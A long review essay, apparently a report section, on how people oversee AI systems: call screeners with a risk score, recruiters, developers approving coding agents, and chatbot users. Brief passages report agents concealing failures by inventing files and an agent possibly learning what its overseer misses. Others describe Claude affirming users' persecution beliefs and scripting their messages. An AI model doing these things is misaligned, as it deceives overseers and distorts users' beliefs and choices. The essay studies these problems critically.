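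The screeners may not have noticed that any score was wrong, since someone who read the records, listened to the caller and gave the score only modest weight would have produced the same pattern. The fault also did not affect families at random, so those with low scores may have been at higher risk in ways that even the corrected score missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool displayed only the score. They think screeners might have spotted the fault if the tool had also shown a summary of the data behind the score, including the zeros, but might equally have trusted that summary and stopped opening the original records.

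### What the screeners knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors about five years after the county introduced the tool. Most knew very little about how it worked. The county publishes technical documents online, but it deliberately told staff little because it feared they would alter their entries to get the score they wanted.

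Staff tried to work out for themselves how the tool produced its scores. They bet on what the score would be, or ran the tool with and without a particular relative and compared the results. Much of what they concluded was right, for example that a long series of earlier reports raises the score. But they also believed that every extra person in a report raises it, when in fact extra children lower it. One screener said that the allegations made no difference, then saw a score go up after new ones were added. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

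The caseworkers had a poor understanding of how the score was produced, but they knew some useful things about when it failed. For instance, they knew that separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score even if the child is safe.

They also knew relevant facts that the tool lacked. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative. The screeners who worked during the fault had an even greater advantage, because the tool did not use the type of allegation until 2018. Radiologists who read a mammogram with AI have less of this advantage, because the AI analyzes the same image they do.

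Workers sometimes departed from the score even when they didn't think it was wrong. The tool predicts what will happen over two years, while screeners mainly ask whether the child is safe now. A supervisor gave the example of teenagers who get a high score when the only complaint is that they skip school. Even if the prediction is accurate, it could be a poor reason to investigate that complaint.

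Staff were less free to disagree than the rules implied. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the tool's flags. Nobody had told staff what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had exceeded an unstated limit in certain months, and some sometimes followed the score against their own judgment. Staff also had to explain each override in writing. The tool's designers meant this to make them stop and think, but staff found it tedious. Some stopped reporting scores they doubted after receiving replies that explained why the score was right. Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to.

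### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when they have a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' maths skills, so he knew which choices were right. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

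Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always. The 75 and 85 per cent versions came from algorithms that software engineers had written for a study published in 2020. He told the recruiters how accurate their AI was, and they practised on the first 12 applications with feedback. The results cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. In the table, the figures for the groups with AI combine his adjusted estimates with the average for the group without it.

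| Recruiter's AI | Right decisions | Accuracy score, 1 to 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Almost always right | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

The accuracy score also reflects how confident the recruiters were. On this measure, those with the weaker AI did slightly better than those with the 85 per cent version (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with extra controls). On the plain count of right decisions, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence that a weaker AI led to better decisions is therefore thin, but it is much clearer that the better AI's ten-point advantage did not carry over to the recruiters who used it.

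Recruiters with the weaker AI also spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent version (p < 0.01). They did not click on significantly more sections, so they seem to have spent longer thinking about much the same information.

However, recruiters with the 85 per cent version spent about as long on each application as those who had no AI. The difference between the two AI groups arose mainly because recruiters with the weaker AI put in more effort, perhaps because Dell'Acqua had warned them that it made mistakes on close calls. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which claims that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI at all. Those with the high-quality AI did slightly better, but not significantly so.

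### Why a better tool may get less checking

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a model in which people weigh the effort of checking against the chance that the AI is wrong, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest. In the model, people who check always make the right decision. Suppose they count the effort as a loss equal to 20 per cent of the value of a right decision. They will then check only if the AI is more than 20 per cent likely to be wrong. The table shows the results for 100 decisions, each worth one point if right.

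| AI is right | Person's choice | Right decisions | Points after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Check | 100 | 80 |
| 85% | Accept | 85 | 85 |
| 95% | Accept | 95 | 95 |
| 99% | Accept | 99 | 99 |

When the AI improves from 75 to 85 per cent, the decisions get worse, but the person is better off because they save the effort. Dell'Acqua's full model is more realistic because the AI's confidence varies between candidates, so people check only the doubtful ones. A more precise AI leaves fewer doubtful cases, and total accuracy can again fall before it rises.

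The fall depends on people being able to find the right answer when they try. If a check took the same effort but was right only 80 per cent of the time, it would not be worth making in any row of the table, and each improvement in the AI would improve decisions. The recruiters without AI were right 72 per cent of the time, so they probably had little to add to an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. An employer would gain little by giving them a worse AI to keep them alert. In Allegheny County, a screener who had just heard the caller could add much more.

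### When people overrule a correct score

People who can override a system can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. Some of Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew that their AI was right more than 99 per cent of the time, yet they got 15 per cent of their decisions wrong, and nearly all of those mistakes must have come from overruling it. Recruiters whose AI was right about 85 per cent of the time were right only 74 per cent of the time themselves, so they introduced about ten more errors than they corrected in every hundred decisions. Both groups kept control of the decision, but they would have done better on this task by accepting every answer the AI gave.

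The tool pointed screeners to families they would have missed. Before they had it, they closed 42 per cent of the reports it would have flagged. Fogliato and colleagues found that once screeners began to investigate more of these reports, the investigations led to services or a reopened case at least as often as before. With the tool, screeners still closed about a third of flagged reports. No one knows how many of those decisions were mistakes, because nobody investigated the families.

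Overrides could also introduce racial bias. Fogliato and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with a policy of investigating the same number of cases, chosen solely by the tool's highest scores.

| Who decided | Investigated, at least one Black child in the report | Investigated, other reports | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
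| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 |

The racial gap was smaller in the screeners' decisions than in the tool's. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of another study of the county, reaches the same conclusion. It quotes one worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the present.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners were fair. When two reports had the same score and the same types of allegation, the odds of an investigation were about 50 per cent higher if a Black child was involved, both before and after the tool was introduced. Screeners seem to have narrowed the gap by giving less weight to scores that differed between the groups, but the other reasons for their decisions widened it again. Those reasons may have included prejudice or real signs of danger that were missing from the data.

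Discretion can also widen a gap. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This contributed to a wider racial gap in who went to jail.

### Conditions for useful disagreement

The hotline and the recruitment experiment differed in at least four ways that could affect whether people correct a system.

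| Condition | Call screeners | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Information the system lacked | The caller's account and correct records | Probably little, since the applications and the AI drew on the same survey |
| Freedom to disagree | Wide for most scores, but a supervisor had to approve closing a flagged report | Complete |
| Incentives | A child's safety, a family's privacy, and managers who monitored overrides | Up to $20 for accuracy |
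| Reliability | No accuracy rate on display, and some scores that seemed erratic | A stated accuracy of about 75%, 85% or more than 99% |

Only the recruiters' AI was varied at random, so the comparison can't show how much each of the other conditions matters. Still, information and discretion seem to depend on each other. The recruiters were free to disagree but had little extra information, and many of their overrides were mistakes. A screener with good reasons to close a flagged report could act on them only if a supervisor agreed, and later only at the risk of adding to a count of overrides that managers were watching. Managers could not tell from that count which overrides were justified. To find out, they would have needed to review samples of both overrides and decisions that followed the score.

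Allegheny County DHS has used the tool since 2016, according to its website. In a May 2024 document, the department says the tool is meant to reduce missed dangers and needless investigations and make the use of data more consistent, and that screeners "always maintain the discretion" over how they use the score (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). But the evidence that screeners used this discretion well comes from 2016 and 2017, when the tool was new. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that these screeners did well partly because they had learned the job without a score, and asked whether later recruits would do as well. When Kawakami and colleagues later visited, only four of the nine screeners they interviewed said they had worked there without the tool.

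## Developers who supervise coding agents

The child-welfare tool gave one score per report and left the next step to a person. A coding agent makes many small decisions and acts on them itself, so its supervisor has to choose which ones to look at. Software developers were the first to use such agents heavily. Logs of their use show how often they approve, interrupt and review an agent's work, but seldom whether they catch its mistakes.

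### Where a person can step in

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and see the results. Suppose a developer asks one to give a shop's customers 10 per cent off orders of £100 or more. The agent finds the code that calculates prices, changes it, writes a test, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again until the test passes. The result is usually a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before the team merges it into the shared code.

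When setting the task, the developer can specify whether the £100 includes delivery and tell the agent to leave payment records alone. Many agents can first write a plan for the developer to approve or send back. During the work, the agent may ask permission before it runs a command or edits a file. The developer can also watch its progress, interrupt it, and review the finished code.

Developers need different knowledge at each of these points. They have to know the shop's rules to notice that a plan omits delivery, and what a folder contains to judge a command that deletes it. Correcting a plan takes seconds, but a good plan can still lead to bad code. At the final review, developers can see all the code, but there may be hundreds of lines to read.

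### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

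Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping. Half of them lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January.)

Anthropic thinks the interruptions suggest that users who approve actions automatically are still supervising the agent, although the rise in automatic approval looks like complacency. On its reading, new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. A person who does this well spends less time on harmless commands and still stops harmful ones.

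However, the interruption rate is weak evidence for that reading. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent mid-task, so interruptions should become more common even if the person pays no more attention. Longer turns would also leave more time to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

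Developers interrupt coding agents for different reasons. Claude classified a sample of interruptions and judged that 32 per cent were to provide missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, people thought the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which they could notice without understanding the code.

Researchers would need to know which turns contained a mistake to tell whether experience brings skill or complacency. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 turns do. Two experienced users each interrupt 90 turns, a rate of 9 per cent, but one stops 70 of the mistakes and the other, who interrupts mostly out of impatience, stops 10. A user who is gaining skill should stop a larger share of mistakes over time, and sooner after they occur, without interrupting more good work, whereas that share should fall if the user is becoming complacent. Randomly assigning people to step-by-step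 or automatic approval would also show how much of the change comes from the approval setting alone.

Interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent was improving over those months, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether the staff also got better at supervising it.

### Approval fatigue

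People who repeatedly answer the same kind of prompt may stop paying attention to what they are approving, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and describes this as a sign that many were clicking by reflex.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that developers review commands carelessly. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which Anthropic interprets as closer scrutiny. But plans also give people more to disagree about, and a developer may reject a safe one because they prefer another design.

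An experiment the company commissioned is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. At one point in each session, the text of a prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

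These testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. The fall during the session could partly reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stress how badly people review prompts, because it published the results to support a product change in which an automated check replaces most of them. Even so, the testers missed 86 per cent of obvious dangers, so developers could do much better on their own projects and still be unreliable.

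The decline described as "fatigue" could come from tiredness or from carelessness learned after many harmless prompts. A break would help a tired reviewer but not a careless one, who might need an occasional prompt that matters. Fewer prompts could help with both problems. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a research system for adjusting how much freedom an agent has, 11 of 21 experienced users said they preferred check-ins at key milestones.

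### Shortcuts that experienced developers use

Logs show what people clicked but not why. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, conducted in July and August 2025, about how they supervised their agents. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

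Much of the supervision happened before the agent wrote any code. Developers maintained files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out plans with it. They split large jobs into small pieces to make each result easier to check. One developer had learned from experience not to leave a whole project to an agent, because it would make a technical decision in one part, forget it, and decide differently hours later.

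The developers rarely watched the agent work. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users monitor closely and step in at the right moment, though these developers gave their agents small tasks that left little to watch. When they did notice trouble, it was often from a crude sign such as an unusually long run. One developer found that once an agent had gone wrong, correcting it seldom worked, so it was better to stop it and start again with a new prompt.

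Most of their checking came at the end, and it was hard work. A developer who wanted to change something like a font size spent "quite a bit of time" understanding code they hadn't written. Every repair could also alter other parts of the code, so each round meant another full review. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that made this manageable:

- Developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
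- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of the changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

Each of these shortcuts can let a mistake through. The agent may depart from the plan, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. In the shop example, the agent might give the discount to orders over £100 but not to orders of exactly £100. If it tests the code with orders of £50 and £150, both tests will pass. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured exactly what the designer wanted. That is probably right, but whoever writes those tests has to think about the £100 order as carefully as a reviewer would.

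Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest of the four, because the developer has the least task skill there. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". A review like this can seem thorough even to the reviewer. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although both agents could have had the same misunderstanding.

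Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. A developer who read everything would often lose the time the agent had saved. But interviews can't show how many errors got through. Some developers also resisted the shortcuts. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code behaved.

### Twice as many pull requests

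A larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), examined code review at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached that point after ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase also reflects other changes at the company. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is an increase to about 1.5 times.

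The company's total volume of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from one fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
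| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before, but the number of changes no human had looked at grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered about 19 per cent of pull requests at first and about 84 per cent by the end.

Quality showed no sign of collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. If careful human review had been catching many serious faults, reversals should have become more common as that review declined. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught those faults, or the earlier reviews had not been catching many. An approval without comment may also come from someone who read the code and found nothing wrong.

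The revert rate and the merge rate can both miss a decline in quality. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a security hole or a confusing design may go unnoticed for years. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because approval became easier to get. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and these figures would not show a loss of that knowledge. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

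Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. People therefore did not seem to be neglecting AI's code in particular. The strain came from the total amount of code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague would need 25 to 50 hours to read one week's work.

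The evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This reverses the pattern for work done without AI and is hard to defend, since newcomers are the least likely to know what their change might break.

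### Misjudging the benefit

Developers may also misjudge whether an AI tool saves them time. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

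The slowdown is probably out of date. METR ran a further experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. It considered the estimate unreliable because some developers had refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The developers' misjudgment in the first trial is still relevant to supervision. They were wrong about their own working time, which they could have checked with a clock, and they would have even less to go on in judging how many of an agent's mistakes they had missed.

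### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears away the abilities that supervision needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"). In their account, users have to pursue a goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps towards it is safe. The agent produces more than anyone can read, so users approve by habit. As in Bainbridge's argument, they then lose track of the work and practise it less, which leaves them poorly prepared when the agent fails.

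The early steps have reasonable support. Developers face more material than they can read, they rely on shortcuts, and the testers who were shown the planted command missed it more often as the number of prompts grew.

The claim about lasting loss of ability is less secure. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who had a chatbot learned less about an unfamiliar library, which is impaired skill formation rather than loss of existing skill. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which people completed more of a first task with a coding agent but understood the code less. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent. However, they may have kept their general skill and lacked only knowledge of that code. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the brain recordings of people writing essays with ChatGPT,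 but these mostly measured activity during use.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of overseeing. The people who did worse had mostly let an AI do the work, and someone who reads an agent's code closely may be getting good practice. The slogan could therefore be true only of developers who approve code by reflex. To find out, researchers would have to assign developers to different ways of supervising for several months, then test whether they could find faults in code without help. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so a session of an hour or two is weak evidence about long-term effects.

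Mitchell and colleagues propose a potential feedback loop. Developers of AI systems use people's approvals as a sign of success, including in training. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce such output, which would make users even less careful. Each link is plausible, and there is evidence that people prefer AI models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that the whole loop has occurred in any agent. They add that an agent might learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice. The research they cite found agents that concealed failures, for instance by making up files, but this does not show that an agent learned what a particular person tends to miss.

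Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents' abilities change faster than people can adjust. They also point to developers who report losing focus. Those reports deserve attention, but METR's trial is a reason not to treat them as measurements. The objection can't be dismissed yet, because some developers have adapted by planning more and delegating smaller tasks.

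Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, to solve the problem. But they object that a user must be alert and knowledgeable to use an explanation, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long day of approvals.

The boldest objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as training makes AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can reward outputs that discourage scrutiny. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which makes human feedback less dependable for correcting models. That seems right, but it also weakens their argument about a feedback loop, since careless human approvals do less damage if training relies on them less.

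Beyond cognitive forcing, they suggest that agents present related changes together for a single review, and that organisations rotate overseers, schedule breaks and have people regularly do the work unaided. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, which most of the studies above did not measure, but they warn that employers could use the results for workplace surveillance. Nobody has tested all these remedies together.

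Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The company that He and colleagues studied had such a target, based on merged pull requests, so a reviewer who sent back a doubtful change would have held up a colleague's count.

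## People who hand everyday judgments to a chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot to solve a puzzle, or whether to forgive a friend, usually has only their own judgment to check the answer against, whereas a developer can test an agent's code before accepting it. They may also be using the chatbot to avoid exercising that judgment. Experiments with reasoning puzzles show how often people in this position accept wrong answers. Personal decisions may have no right answer. The largest body of evidence on people handing these decisions to a chatbot is a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude.

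### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the result.

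Three experiments with nearly 1,400 people used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people will say the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It always included a short explanation. The third experiment, with 450 people online, also tested whether money and feedback made people more careful. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

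| Group | No AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

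The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Without AI, people got 54 per cent of the questions wrong. The chatbot's errors lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall, or by about 27 points on the questions where people consulted it, if the whole loss came from those questions. On that assumption, people would have answered correctly on their own in only about a third of the cases where they followed a wrong answer.

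Following a wrong answer is also weak evidence of how someone was thinking. Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender. Across the experiments, people followed the chatbot on 73 per cent of the occasions when they consulted it and it was wrong. But this would include a person who read the explanation carefully, tried the sum and was convinced, even though they lacked only the skill to do the task.

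Access to the chatbot made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without AI. Some of the increase was justified, since they also got more questions right overall, about 51 per cent against 46. But confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately, and were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. A user who checks only when unsure would therefore miss many of its errors.

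### What made people more careful

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each question. The time limit made them less accurate with or without AI, but there was no clear evidence that it made them worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They followed 72 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 75 per cent among people who could take their time.

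Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers that they consulted, compared with 20 per cent for people without the bonus and feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were more selective and not just more suspicious.

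However, people with the bonus and feedback also did much better on the one question they had to answer without AI. The accuracy gap between working alone and having a chatbot that was wrong therefore did not shrink. It was about 12 percentage points without the bonus and feedback and 19 with them, though one question per person gives only a rough baseline. Better motivation improved people's reasoning in general, but wrong advice still made it considerably worse.

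The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay alone reduced overreliance in their maze task, so the money may have been enough to produce the effect here. Everyday decisions rarely come with such feedback.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking, or did better on a short intelligence test, were less likely to. These are correlations, and the same abilities help people solve the puzzles.

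As in the experiments with doctors, the AI could help people on average even though its wrong answers did harm. The chatbot was wrong about half the time. Based on the figures from the first experiment, access to it would raise average accuracy unless it was wrong on more than about 64 per cent of questions.

### What people report about their own thinking

Unlike people solving puzzles in a laboratory, people at work choose their own tasks and live with the results. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported how much critical thinking each involved.

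Workers who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do it reported more. This fits the idea that people check an answer when they think they can improve it, but the survey can't show what caused what. People may trust AI most with routine tasks that need little thought, or those who think hard about the output may find its faults and lose confidence in it.

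Self-reports can also mislead because workers can report a check they decided to skip, but not one that never occurred to them. People also differ in what they count as critical thinking, and someone who quickly makes a sound judgment on an easy task may feel they gave it no thought. The developers in METR's trial misjudged even how long their work had taken.

Fernandes and colleagues tested more directly how well people judge their own performance in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*. In their first study, 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, then estimated how many they got right. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that solved the problems without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

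People with greater AI literacy were more confident about their own performance but judged it less accurately. This gives reason to doubt that teaching people about AI will make them better overseers, but it doesn't show that such teaching does harm. The literacy score came from people's ratings of their own knowledge, so someone who tends to rate themselves highly would score well on literacy and also overestimate their result. Researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group about AI to find out whether the knowledge itself makes people's self-judgments less accurate.

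The cover-letter writers also felt in control whether or not they had let more mistakes through. People who want to know whether they still judge well with a chatbot therefore need someone else to check some of their answers, but for personal decisions nobody has a set of correct answers to check against.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how conversations with an assistant might weaken people's agency. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that any of these is true:

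- The person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate.
- The person's value judgments are not true to their own values.
- The person's actions, or actions taken on their behalf, do not fit their values.

A woman might ask an AI assistant to help her decide whether to leave her job. If the assistant falsely convinces her that she could never find another one, it has distorted her beliefs. If it persuades her to put salary first when she cares most about creative work, it has distorted her value judgment. If she sees the facts and her priorities clearly but sends a resignation letter, drafted by the assistant, that is far angrier than she is, only her action is distorted.

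Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. Transcripts rarely show these, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of the distortions. For example, a conversation in which an assistant confirms a user's unsupported theory about a government plot could distort the user's beliefs, so it has disempowerment potential even if the user doesn't end up believing the theory more.

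They analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations where distortion was unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the conversations themselves. Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic.

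Anthropic's own account of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

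The severe rates are also the least certain. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in 10,000, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe ratings for actions. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with people's, over 95 per cent were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, where "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise.

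### What people asked for

The potential for distortion varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, as did roughly 5 per cent of those on health and of those on society and culture. Software development made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, but its rate was below 1 per cent, since people's values are seldom at stake in tasks like fixing a bug.

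Claude usually contributed to a false belief by agreeing with something the user already suspected, or by claiming to know things it couldn't, such as what another person was thinking. It seldom invented the belief. In some severe cases it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user, and the story grew as the conversation went on.

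Users who wanted a value judgment typically asked for a verdict on someone they knew, and Claude gave one, calling a partner "toxic" or telling the user to leave. When users wanted help deciding what to do, Claude most often wrote a complete script. Some users asked for one romantic message after another and received exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

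In most of these conversations, users asked for what they got and rarely objected. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up agency and that Claude went along with it. That seems a fair description of the exchanges, but "voluntarily" is a strong word for some of these users. Potential for distortion was more common when users were in distress or treated Claude as an authority, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

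### Ratings at the time and after acting

Sharma and colleagues applied the same analysis to more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

They also looked for signs that a distortion had become real, such as a user saying they had sent a drafted message and regretted it. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own, but stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

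The ratings come from different conversations, so they don't show that the same people enjoy handing over a decision and regret it later. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of a distorted action, and somebody who writes that the message "wasn't me" is unlikely to click thumbs up. The finding about false beliefs is more informative, since a person who has come to believe something false has no reason to complain. It suggests that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a conversation left someone better informed.

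The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models may also have made fewer obvious mistakes, which would have reduced complaints about mistakes and made troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

### What chat logs leave out

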